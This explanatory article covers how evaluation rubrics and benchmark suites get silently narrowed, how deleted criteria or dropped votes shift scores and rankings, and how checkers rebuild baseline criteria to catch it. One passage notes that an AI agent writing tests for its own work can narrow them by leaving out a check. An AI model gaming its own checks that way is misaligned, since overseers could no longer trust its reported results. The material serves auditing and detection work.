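# Detecting silently narrowed evaluation criteria in rubrics and benchmark suites

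## Evaluation criteria and the ways they are narrowed

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system a set of tasks and scores its output. The score depends on both the system and the criteria, which are the things the evaluation checks. A criterion can be as small as one line of a marking scheme ("gives the correct dose") or as large as a whole benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Whoever runs the evaluation can narrow the criteria by removing one, limiting what it covers or reducing its weight. The evaluation still produces a score, usually under the same name, and most readers will assume it means what it did before.

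Criteria can be called narrowed only by comparison with a baseline, which is the set of criteria that should apply according to a plan, a specification or an earlier version. If the baseline never included a check for safety warnings, an evaluation without that check may be poor, but its criteria have not narrowed.

### From one criterion to a headline score

A program can check some answers, such as a number or code that must pass certain tests. Each such task is a test item, and the score is the share of items the system gets right. Open-ended answers, such as a research summary or medical advice, need judgement, which evaluators often write down as a rubric, a list of criteria that usually have weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational assessment and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic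 rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Outsiders are more likely to notice a missing criterion in a finely divided rubric, because a grader using a holistic one can adopt a narrower notion of quality without removing anything from the written rubric.

The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades an AI system's outputs. Grader instructions specify what to check and how to score it. They can change while the rubric stays the same.

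Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source grading software and spell out its arithmetic. The judge receives one criterion at a time and answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a short explanation. In the simplest case, where every criterion is yes-or-no, let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$ and let $v_i$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Then

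$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

and the software clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The lower half of the fraction is the denominator, the total points available. A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty: it takes points off the top when the answer commits the fault, and it never enters the denominator.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried the software on ResearcherBench, a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research for systems that search the literature and write up what they find. Its rubrics contain 931 criteria, about 14 per question, with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core finding). An invented question with a shorter rubric is enough to follow one answer through:

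- states the main finding (weight 3)
- discusses the strongest evidence against it (weight 3)
- compares two methods (weight 2)
- dates every source (weight 1)
- defines the key term (weight 1)

Suppose the answer states the finding, compares two methods and defines the term, but leaves its sources undated and mentions only in half a sentence that some studies disagree. The judge marks the criteria for counter-evidence and dates as unmet, so the answer earns 6 points out of 10, or 0.60. The benchmark then averages 65 such scores into one number per system. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Rao and Callison-Burch obtained 0.692 for Gemini DeepResearch, 0.620 for OpenAI DeepResearch and 0.579 for Grok3 DeepSearch. These averages may in turn become part of a benchmark suite, a set of benchmarks whose results are reported together or combined into one score. Readers of the suite's results can't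 see that this answer gave the dissenting studies only half a sentence.

Changing the judge alone can move a score a long way. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and kept the same rubrics, the score for OpenAI's system went from 0.620 to 0.771. So a jump between two published scores is weak evidence of narrowing if the judge may also have changed.

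The other is how the software handles a "cannot assess" verdict. It has several options, and the usual one in the paper's benchmark runs is to skip the criterion, which removes it from both the numerator and the denominator of the score. Had the judge returned "cannot assess" on the counter-evidence criterion, the invented answer would have scored 6 out of 7, or 0.86, without anyone editing the rubric. Because criteria are skipped separately for each answer, two systems can be scored on somewhat different criteria for the same question.

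### Where narrowing happens

Criteria can be narrowed in six main places. The table shows how a change at each one affects the score of the invented answer above, which was 0.60 under the baseline criteria.

| Place | Example | Result for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a rubric item | The maintainer removes the counter-evidence criterion. | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Rewording an item to cover fewer cases | "Discusses the strongest evidence against it" becomes "acknowledges that contrary evidence exists". | 9/10 = 0.90 |
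| Telling the grader to ignore something | The judge's instructions gain a line: do not mark answers down for thin treatment of contrary evidence. | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Cutting a weight | The counter-evidence criterion falls from 3 points to 1. | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Dropping test items | The maintainer removes the whole question and averages over the other 64. | The answer no longer counts |
| Leaving a benchmark out of a suite or report | The developer publishes its coding and mathematics results and omits this benchmark. | 0.60, which no reader sees |

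Some of these changes are easier to detect than others. Deleting an item or cutting its weight shrinks the score's denominator, which someone who knows the correct total can notice. Rewording an item changes neither the number of criteria nor their weights. Adding a line to the grader instructions leaves the rubric itself unchanged, so a reader who asked for the rubric would receive the complete original. Deleting a penalty is also easy to miss, because penalties were never part of the denominator. It raises the scores of answers that commit the fault and leaves all other scores unchanged.

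A rise of 0.26 on one question out of 65 lifts the benchmark average by only 0.004. But if the maintainer removes the counter-evidence criterion from every rubric, the effect no longer averages away, and the benchmark stops checking whether systems deal with contrary evidence. Narrowing reliably changes what a score measures, but it doesn't always raise the score. If the maintainer had instead deleted the criterion about the main finding, which the answer met, the answer's score would have dropped to 3 out of 7, or 0.43.

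Older work on benchmarks covers some of this. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, catalogued 44 practices that can make reported results misleading or hard to check. Three of them correspond to the last two rows of the table. "Subset hacking" is cutting a benchmark down until one's own model wins. "Benchmark hacking" is choosing easier benchmarks, or reporting only those on which the model does well. "File drawer" is failing to report negative results. The catalogue emphasizes language models tested on public benchmarks and has no entry for a deleted rubric item or an altered instruction to a judge. Leech and colleagues offer existence proofs but do not estimate how common any of the practices is.

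### Silent and announced narrowing

A narrowing is silent when it is not stated where a reader of the result would see it, regardless of the intentions of whoever made the change. For example, a maintainer who records a deleted criterion in the benchmark's code history but does not update the leaderboard's label has told other maintainers about the change, but not the leaderboard's readers. The location of a disclosure therefore matters as much as its existence. Leech and colleagues describe a subtle form of cherry-picking in which researchers put the best result in the main table and leave the variations to an appendix. They also consider the argument that full reporting would cure most bad practice, but reply that readers cannot sensibly digest hundreds of pages of supplementary material.

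OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is an example of an announced narrowing. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that still rated "high" or above in any category once its safeguards were in place.

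On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which left out persuasion. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states in a separate bullet point that persuasion risks "will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework". OpenAI said it would instead handle them through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The change log of the new document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats this, and the main text gives a reason. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI believes persuasion risks do not fit the criteria.

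This was a substantial narrowing. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" on persuasion. Under the 2023 rules, a "high" rating blocked release, so OpenAI dropped a criterion that its models were one level away from failing. Even if the decision was wrong, anyone who read the announcement knew that later results under the framework would not cover persuasion and could discount them accordingly.

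A second change in the same document is harder to classify. In 2023 OpenAI committed to evaluating both base models and "fine-tuned versions" given further training for the particular kind of misuse under test. In the 2025 text, fine-tuning depends on how much access outsiders will have to the model, for example whether its weights will be released. A footnote adds that if a model did not reach the "high" threshold, versions fine-tuned from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has risen significantly. This change is not among the 12 key changes listed in the change log, where the nearest entry is about providing "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and, as quoted in Fortune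 (2025), accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

"Quietly" seems about right, since neither the announcement nor the change log mentions the change, though readers can see it by comparing the 2023 and 2025 texts. The new wording is also public, the log is presented as covering only key changes, and OpenAI still commits to testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, which may itself require a separate variant.

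Persuasion later returned to a list of risks that OpenAI addresses, but without a commitment to test for it before release. The list is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it includes "harmful manipulation", with election interference as one example. In the same document, OpenAI says that many of these risks are better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by evaluating models beforehand. A reader who checked only the headings could easily conclude that OpenAI had committed to a pre-release test. The baseline may soon change again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as of August 2026.

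### Neighbouring problems

Other practices make a score misleading without changing the criteria. A developer may train a model on the test data, so that it has already seen the questions. Leech and colleagues cite a case in which Gemini 1.0 Ultra went from 74.4% to 89.0% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, after a single exposure to the test. A developer may also fabricate a score without applying any criteria, or test several variants of a model and publish only the best.

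Rerunning the published model under the full baseline criteria would help to tell these apart. A model trained on the test would reproduce its score, and the best of several variants would come close, allowing for some luck. A fabricated score would probably not reappear under any criteria. A score obtained by deleting, rewording or down-weighting a criterion would reappear only if the rerun used the same narrowed criteria. Leaving a whole benchmark out of a report is the exception, because every published score would be reproduced and the problem is the missing scores.

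The categories can overlap. If someone discovers that a model has trained on part of a test and drops those items, they have narrowed the criteria to fix a different fault. The term "narrowing" describes only what happened to the criteria, so whether an exclusion was justified has to be argued separately.

### Who narrows criteria, and why

Developers are the most obvious source of narrowed criteria, because they choose which results to publish about their own models. Leech and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the fact that the people who build a system also certify that it beats the competition, while the publication process usually blocks negative results. They add that AI companies now use evaluations as marketing while making them look like academic science. Benchmark maintainers can also narrow criteria, and their edits to a shared rubric or test set change the scores of every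 system later run on it. AI agents are a newer source. Chen and colleagues describe agents that generate and revise their own rubrics. An agent that writes the tests for its own work can narrow the criteria by leaving out a check.

Cost, like self-interest, can lead people to narrow criteria, and it is easy to quantify with LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call to the judge for each criterion, so grading three systems on 931 criteria with two judges took 5,586 calls. Halving the number of criteria would have halved the calls. Criteria can also be lost by mistake, for instance when someone drops a line while copying a rubric into a new file, or when a judge repeatedly returns "cannot assess" and the software skips the criterion each time.

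Even a sincere attempt to improve a benchmark can narrow it in a particular direction. On ResearcherBench, the two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% for criteria about enumeration and depth. A maintainer who pruned the least reliable criteria, which is respectable measurement practice, would remove those about critical analysis first. Leech and colleagues mark which practices in their catalogue are plausibly accidental, and they include benchmark hacking but not subset hacking. An outsider looking at a shortened list of results often can't tell whether the narrowing was accidental. Showing why criteria narrowed usually takes more evidence than showing that they did.

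## How removing criteria changes scores and rankings

The effect of deleting a criterion on an answer's score depends on the criterion's weight, whether the answer met it, and how well the answer did on the remaining criteria. For a rubric without penalties, one line of algebra gives the exact change.

### Deleting a rubric item

Let $W$ be the total weight of the rubric and $S$ the answer's score as a fraction, so that the answer earned $SW$ points. Someone deletes a criterion of weight $w$. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer met that criterion and 0 if it did not. The deletion takes $cw$ points off the numerator and $w$ points off the denominator, so the score changes by

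$$\frac{SW - cw}{W - w} - S = \frac{w(S - c)}{W - w}$$

An answer that earns 13 of 20 points scores 65%. Deleting a 4-point item that it failed raises the score to 13 of 16, or 81.25%. The formula gives the same increase, 4 × 0.65 / 16 = 0.1625. If the answer had met the item, deleting the item would have lowered the score to 9 of 16, or 56.25%.

The formula also covers several deletions at once if $w$ is their combined weight and $c$ is the share of that weight the answer earned. A deletion therefore raises the score exactly when the answer did worse on the deleted items than on the rubric as a whole. A reader who knows that the full rubric had 20 points can work out limits on the original score from a reported 81.25% on 16 points. The answer earned 13 of those 16 points and would have earned between 0 and 4 of the missing points, so its full score was between 65% and 85%.

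When an item is removed from a rubric, answers that failed it gain more if their scores were already high. If a 4-point item is removed from a 20-point rubric, an answer that failed it but earned 13 points gains 16.25 percentage points (from 65% to 81.25%), while one that earned 6 points gains 7.5 (from 30% to 37.5%). On a single question, the smaller denominator can't change the ranking by itself, because it is the same for every answer. Two answers swap places only if the higher-scoring one met the removed item, the other failed it, and the lead was smaller than the item's weight.

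When a benchmark averages percentage scores over many questions, deleting items that every system failed can still change the ranking. Suppose a maintainer deletes a 5-point item from one 10-point question and a 1-point item from another, and that two systems earned no points on either item. System A scored 5/10 and 2/10 on the two questions, an average of 35%, and system B scored 2/10 and 6/10, an average of 40%. After the deletions, A has 5/5 and 2/9, an average of 61%, and B has 2/5 and 6/9, an average of 53%. A now ranks above B because each remaining point on the first question, where A did better, counts twice as much as before, while each point on the second counts only slightly more.

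### Deleting a penalty

Deleting a penalty affects scores differently from deleting a positive item, because the scoring rule that Rao and Callison-Burch use leaves penalties out of the denominator. Deleting a penalty of $p$ points raises the score of an answer that committed the fault by $p$ divided by the positive total, whatever the answer's score was. An answer that earned 17 of 20 positive points and lost 4 to a penalty again scores 65%. Without the penalty it scores 85%, a gain of 20 percentage points, compared with 16.25 from deleting a failed 4-point item.

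Clipping negative totals to 0 can hide a deleted penalty, because the worst answers may keep the same published score. An answer with 2 positive points and two penalties of 4 points each has a raw total of −6, which the software reports as 0. If a maintainer deletes one of the penalties, the total rises to −2, but the reported score is still 0.

Rubrics made up only of penalties are an exception. The software scores them as 1 minus the share of the total penalty weight that the answer triggered, so the penalties form the denominator. The deletion formula then applies, where avoiding a fault counts as meeting a criterion.

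*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) notes that HealthBench, a benchmark of healthcare conversations with physician-written rubrics, gives some criteria negative weights to penalize harmful content. Anyone working out how a deletion would affect such a benchmark should first check its scoring code to see which points make up the denominator.

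### Dropping a benchmark from a suite

A suite that averages its benchmarks equally behaves like a rubric in which every item has weight 1 and earns partial credit. Suppose two models have these scores:

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| 2 | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| 3 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| 4 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| 5 | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| Average of all five | 60 | 62 | +2 |
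| Average without benchmark 5 | 65 | 64 | −1 |

B leads on the full suite. If A's developer leaves out the fifth benchmark, A leads by a point, even though every number in the shorter table is correct.

A simple procedure finds the smallest set of removals that reverses a ranking:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the trailing model's score from the leader's. If the benchmarks have unequal weights, multiply each difference by its weight.
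2. Add up the differences. The total is positive, because the leader leads.
3. Remove the benchmark with the largest difference and check the total again. Continue until the total turns negative.

In the example, the differences add up to +10 and the largest is +14, so removing that one criterion brings the total to −4 and reverses the ranking. Removing the largest differences first always gives the smallest set that reverses the ranking, because it leaves the lowest total possible for that number of removals. Only the sign of the total matters, since both models' scores are divided by the same remaining denominator.

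On a leaderboard with many models, one can run the procedure for the leader against each rival, and the smallest result is the number of removals needed to move the leader out of first place. Putting a chosen model on top is harder, because the same set of removals has to put it ahead of every rival. With a dozen benchmarks, there are only about 4,000 subsets, so a computer can try them all. The sorted procedure can also fail when a suite averages tasks within families and then averages the families, because removing one task makes the other tasks in its family count for more.

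If removing one criterion reverses a ranking, the lead is fragile, but this doesn't by itself show tampering, because many legitimate leads are just as fragile.

### A measured case: EHR-Bench

*EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing groups of tasks from a Chinese recruitment benchmark, which includes tasks such as drafting job descriptions and ranking candidates. The benchmark has 8,336 test instances across twelve tasks, grouped into six equally weighted families. The researchers evaluated twelve models, then recalculated the average score six times, leaving out a different family each time. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the full suite with 74.53 and stayed first in four of the six recalculations.

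The positions of the other models follow from the published family scores. GLM-5.3, which came sixth on the full suite, moved the most:

| Family left out | Leader | Leader's margin (points) | Position of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Generation | Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Extraction | Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Classification | Claude Opus 5 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Retrieval | Kimi K3 | 0.01 | 6 |
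| Text similarity | Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 8 |
| Ranking | GLM-5.3 | 0.09 | 1 |

One omission out of six could move GLM-5.3 from sixth to first, and another could move it to eighth. The three lowest models kept their places throughout. The top four models are within 0.52 points of each other on the full suite, so small changes can reorder them, while the bottom models are further apart. The new leaders' margins are too small to mean much (0.09 points in one case), but press releases tend to report first place rather than the margin.

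GLM-5.3 did badly on the ranking family because it returned some invalid lists. When a model ranks jobs for a candidate, it must list every job exactly once, and a list that omits or repeats a job scores zero. GLM-5.3 broke this rule on 43 of 361 lists, while Claude Opus 5 never did. If a maintainer dropped the invalid lists from the average instead of scoring them as zero, GLM-5.3's score on that task would rise from 84.92 to about 96.4. Doing the same for both ranking tasks would raise its overall score from 73.54 to about 74.55, just above Claude Opus 5's 74.53. The suite would still contain all twelve tasks, and readers could detect the change only from the smaller denominators of the two ranking tasks, one down from 361 to 318 and the other from 116 to 115.

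### Why diverse suites are more fragile

The deletion formula also explains why some suites tolerate removals better than others. Let $\bar{d}$ be the leader's average margin over $n$ equally weighted benchmarks and $d_j$ its margin on benchmark $j$. Removing benchmark $j$ changes the average margin by

$$\frac{\bar{d} - d_j}{n - 1}$$

In the five-benchmark example, this is (2 − 14)/4 = −3, which turns a lead of 2 into a deficit of 1. If the benchmarks correlate closely, the leader has a similar margin on each one, so $d_j$ is close to $\bar{d}$ and removing any one benchmark barely changes the average margin. In the extreme case of five copies of the same benchmark, removing any four leaves the ranking unchanged. In a diverse suite, each model wins some benchmarks and loses others by large margins. These margins nearly cancel, so the average margin is small and removing one benchmark can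 easily change its sign.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured the relationship between a benchmark's diversity and its stability. They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Their diversity measure is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and about 1 when the rankings look random. To measure sensitivity, they mix random labels into a task, which pulls all models' scores towards chance in the same proportion. The task still ranks the models the same way, but the gaps between their scores shrink, so it counts for less in the average. Randomising all the labels amounts to removing the task. Their algorithm searches for the combination of noise levels across tasks that changes the overall ranking most.

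On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a suite of six quite different tasks, diversity was 0.82. The search found noise levels that reversed the order of 54% of all model pairs and moved one of the 100 models about 85 places. SuperGLUE, a suite of more similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search reversed 12% of pairs. Across the seven suites that average scores, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96. The plot also contains artificial suites that Zhang and Hardt built to be perfectly uniform or perfectly random. If the correlation includes these suites, they probably strengthen it.

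These results overstate the effect of dropping a single benchmark, because the search could cut several tasks to 1% of their weight at once. Under a milder limit, where no task could lose more than half its weight, the search still reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model about 45 places. A model's rank can also change greatly in a suite with low diversity. GLUE, an older suite of language tasks, had a diversity of only 0.16, yet the full search moved one of its 87 models about 62 places. Zhang and Hardt add that the Open LLM Leaderboard accepts almost any model, so unusual models may explain part of its instability.

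A more recent attempt to quantify the problem is Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, a single-author preprint. It estimates how many independent things a suite measures. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of $k$ benchmarks, the effective dimensionality is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which is 1 if all benchmarks correlate perfectly and $k$ if they are uncorrelated. For a suite of twelve common benchmarks, Wang obtained 2.11 over all 295 models but 4.80 over the better half. Weak and strong models differ on nearly everything, so most benchmarks agree about them, while strong models differ from one another in particular skills. This fits EHR-Bench, where omissions reordered the top and left the bottom alone. Part of the increase is mechanical, however, since selecting models by their average score removes the wide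 gaps that made the benchmarks agree.

Wang also split the twelve benchmarks at random into six visible and six hidden ones, 500 times. The top model changed in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five changed. These figures seem to come from comparing the two halves, which share no benchmarks. A ranking based on six published benchmarks would probably differ less often from the full-suite ranking, because those six also make up half of the full average.

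### Rank reversal without any removal

Adding a model can also change rankings. Wang's corollary on rank reversal covers this case, not the removal of benchmarks. According to the corollary, if $d_{\text{eff}} < n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of models, adding one model can reverse the order of two existing ones under any method that rescales scores relative to the current set of models. If $d_{\text{eff}} \geq n - 1$, the ranking is supposed to be immune to such reversals under any method that ignores a constant added to all scores.

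A simple counterexample contradicts the claim of immunity. Suppose a leaderboard rescales each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the results. Model A scores 60, 60 and 50 on three benchmarks, and model B scores 50, 50 and 100. A wins two of the three benchmarks and leads by 0.67 to 0.33. With two models, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, which equals $n - 1$, so the claim implies that the ranking is immune. Adding model C, which scores 100, 100 and 50, lowers A's rescaled scores on the first two benchmarks to 0.2 and its average to 0.13. B's average stays at 0.33, so B now ranks above A.

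Even when $n$ includes C, effective dimensionality can't exceed $n - 1$, and it reaches that value only when the correlation matrix has $n - 1$ equal non-zero eigenvalues. Almost every real leaderboard therefore falls under the first half of the corollary, so a checker can't use the corollary to distinguish stable leaderboards from unstable ones.

Zhang and Hardt found that adding low-ranked models to HELM, a suite that ranks models by how often they beat each other, changed the order of the top models. This can't happen on a leaderboard that averages raw scores. So when two models swap places, a checker should find out how the leaderboard combines its scores, and whether new models have joined, before suspecting that someone dropped a benchmark.

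### Dropping a handful of votes

Some leaderboards rank models by votes instead of benchmark scores. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one, so each vote plays the part of a test item. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

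The strengths that best explain all the votes determine the ranking.

Finding the smallest reversing set is harder here, because every vote affects the estimated strength of every model. Trying all subsets is hopeless. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that checking every way to drop 4 observations out of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per check. They propose an approximation instead:

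1. Give every observation a weight of 1, so that dropping it means setting its weight to 0.
2. Calculate how fast the result changes as each weight changes, near the original value of 1.
3. Sort the observations by this influence and drop the ones that push the result furthest in the chosen direction.
4. Repeat the full analysis without them.

This generalises the procedure for suite averages, where a benchmark's influence on the total is just its score difference, so the sorting is exact. In a Bradley–Terry model the influences are only approximate, so the last step checks the result by repeating the analysis without the selected votes. If the ranking flips, dropping those votes is enough to change it, but if it doesn't, some other small set might still do so.

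Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to several leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They compared models near the top with their closest rivals first and confirmed every reversal by refitting. In a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping 2 votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of these models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Dropping 3 votes changed the top five.

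Other leaderboards needed more removals, though most were still fragile. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena, 18 of 10,501 on Webdev Arena and 61 of 24,469 on Search Arena. MT-bench, in which experts compared answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much less fragile and required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference. They also found that fragility depends on the gap between the models' scores, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to MT-bench's design. MT-bench covered only six models, and the gap between its top two may have been larger.

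The Arena figure describes a worst case. There are about 1.65 billion ways to pick 2 votes out of 57,477, so losing 2 at random would almost never change the leader. The leader is more likely to change if someone chooses which votes to exclude, or applies a rule that happens to remove influential ones. For example, a rule against "implausible" votes might well remove a top model's losses to much weaker models.

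Publishing confidence intervals doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where a model was the sole leader even after allowing for sampling error, but lost that position when they dropped a small fraction of the votes. Broderick and colleagues give a general explanation. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, but this sensitivity depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise in the data, so more data don't remove it. They recommend keeping fragile results and treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. For a leaderboard, that would mean not relying on the order of two nearly tied models.

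### When a safety-critical item disappears

Removing a safety check may hardly affect scores or rankings. Suppose a 50-point rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care. An answer that omits this but gets everything else right scores 90%, and deleting the item raises its score to 100%. If ten of a benchmark's 200 questions have such an item, and a system loses only those points on all ten, deleting the items raises its average score by only half a percentage point.

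Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Ismail and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians wrote five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. Frontier models scored 80 to 90% on simple, low-stakes items but met only 32.4 to 41.7% of the critical ones, which had a weight of 5. More than half of the critical criteria went unmet by every model. These percentages may not carry over to ordinary medical questions, since there were only five scenarios and they were chosen to be hard. But if no model meets an item, deleting it can't change the order of the models on that question, so a checker who only compares rankings will probably miss the deletion.

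Based on their literature review, Jiang and colleagues recommend "non-compensable safety caps", which limit the score of any answer that fails a critical item, however well it does elsewhere. With a hypothetical cap of 40%, the answer that omits emergency care would score 40% instead of 90%. Deleting the item would then raise the answer's score by 60 points, and deleting all ten would raise the benchmark average by 3 points instead of half a point. These larger increases would be much easier to notice, but the cap would also give a developer whose model fails the item more reason to want it removed.

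With a cap, one verdict can greatly change a question's score. The two LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared on ResearcherBench agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. Under a 40% cap, a disagreement about emergency care would change the question's score by 60 points, so critical items probably need a second judge or a human check. If someone deletes the cap but keeps the item, the answer's score goes back from 40% to 90% while the list of criteria, their weights and the denominator stay the same, so the baseline criteria need to include the caps too.

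## Reconstructing the criteria that should have been applied

A report can look complete even when a criterion is missing. To notice the gap, a checker needs a separate list of the baseline criteria, and usually has to assemble it from whatever the developer, the benchmark's creators and other companies have put in writing. The checker then compares this list with the new report line by line.

### Building the inventory

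Baseline criteria can come from several kinds of document:

- the developer's safety framework, which may commit it to certain tests before a release
- a pre-registered plan, in which evaluators publicly record what they will measure before they start
- the benchmark's paper and code repository, which define the items, the scoring rule and conditions such as the number of attempts allowed
- the developer's earlier reports, which show what it has tested and published before
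- archived web pages, which preserve earlier versions of the other documents

The procedure has six steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the new report, including its appendices and any list of corrections.
2. Collect the version of each baseline document that was in force when the evaluation began.
3. Write one row per criterion, as finely as the documents allow. "Cybersecurity" is too coarse if the framework names three separate tests. For a benchmark, record the repository version, the number of items, the scoring rule, and any penalties or caps.
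4. Note the source and date of each row, and whether the source promised the test or only described it.
5. Finish the list before looking at the new results. Someone who already suspects a gap can easily define the criteria in a way that produces one.
6. Search the whole report for each criterion, matching by meaning instead of exact wording. A second person should repeat the search for anything that seems to be missing.

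Dated copies matter because developers edit system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model, after publishing them. On 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, changing the description of one of its commitments from "all future models" exceeding the previous model's capabilities to "all future frontier models" exceeding them. According to the card's list of corrections, the first version had misquoted the original commitment in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, and the new wording matches it. Someone comparing only the two versions of the Opus 4.6 card would conclude that Anthropic had narrowed the commitment. The inventory should therefore cite the document that made a commitment, not a later paraphrase of it.

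### Matching the inventory to the new report

Each row gets one of four statuses: present, changed, absent with a reason, or absent without one. This table is an invented example for an imaginary developer's latest model:

| Criterion | Source of the baseline | In the new report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert test of help with biological weapons | Safety framework, which promises results at every release | Full results | Present |
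| Test of whether the model can copy itself to other computers | Safety framework, which promises results at every release | No mention | Absent without a reason |
| Coding benchmark with 500 items | Benchmark paper and previous report | A score based on 480 items | Changed |
| Multilingual questions | Previous report | A note that all recent models score above 95% | Absent with a reason |
| Test for social bias | Previous report | No mention | Absent without a reason |
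| Mathematics contest | Several competitors' reports | No mention | Absent without a reason |

The changed row is the easiest to miss, because a search for the benchmark's name would still find it and nothing would seem wrong. The checker should also note whether the developer disclosed the change. OpenAI's new rule on testing fine-tuned models would count as changed, with a note that OpenAI's change log omits it. Persuasion would count as absent with a reason, even if the reason is bad, because the status records only whether the developer gave one.

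Matching benchmarks by section heading is unreliable. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but developers presented it as one in only 53.7% of cases. In other cases, they listed it under headings such as "reasoning" or "post-training". A checker who looked only in the coding section would have wrongly recorded it as absent.

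Criteria that appear in the new report but not in the inventory are also worth listing. A developer may have replaced a difficult test with an easier one under the same heading, and the removal and addition are easier to understand together.

### How much an absence proves

Three rows are missing from the invented table without explanation, and some are more suspicious than others. The strongest baseline is a prior commitment. The imaginary developer promised to publish results for the self-copying test at every release, so it either broke the promise or published the results somewhere else. The exact wording matters because a developer can promise to run a test without promising to publish the result, and many commitments are qualified by words like "ordinarily".

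The developer's previous report is weaker evidence, because publishing a bias test once doesn't commit the developer to repeating it. Some reports contain both kinds of baseline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 separated a set of mandated evaluations from other material, such as a report on the model's welfare. If a later card left out both, the missing mandated evaluations would need more explanation.

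A benchmark's own paper defines what a score under that name should mean. This makes it strong evidence that 480 items aren't the full benchmark, but it doesn't require anyone to run the benchmark.

Common practice is the weakest baseline because developers' choices of benchmarks overlap so little. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected data on, 63.2% were used by a single developer and 38.5% appeared in just one release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most frequent, HMMT 2025, appeared in 16%.

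Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little such an absence proves. Suppose that a developer with a bad result to hide always omits the benchmark. Finding the benchmark missing then multiplies the odds that the developer is hiding something by

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{nothing to hide})}$$

AIME 2025 was missing from 53.2% of announcements. If nearly all of those absences were innocent, a missing AIME 2025 result multiplies the odds of deliberate omission by about 1.9, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 17%. For HMMT 2025, the factor is 1.2 and the suspicion rises to only 12%. If developers innocently omit a promised result 5% of the time (an assumed figure), the factor is 20 and the suspicion rises to 69%.

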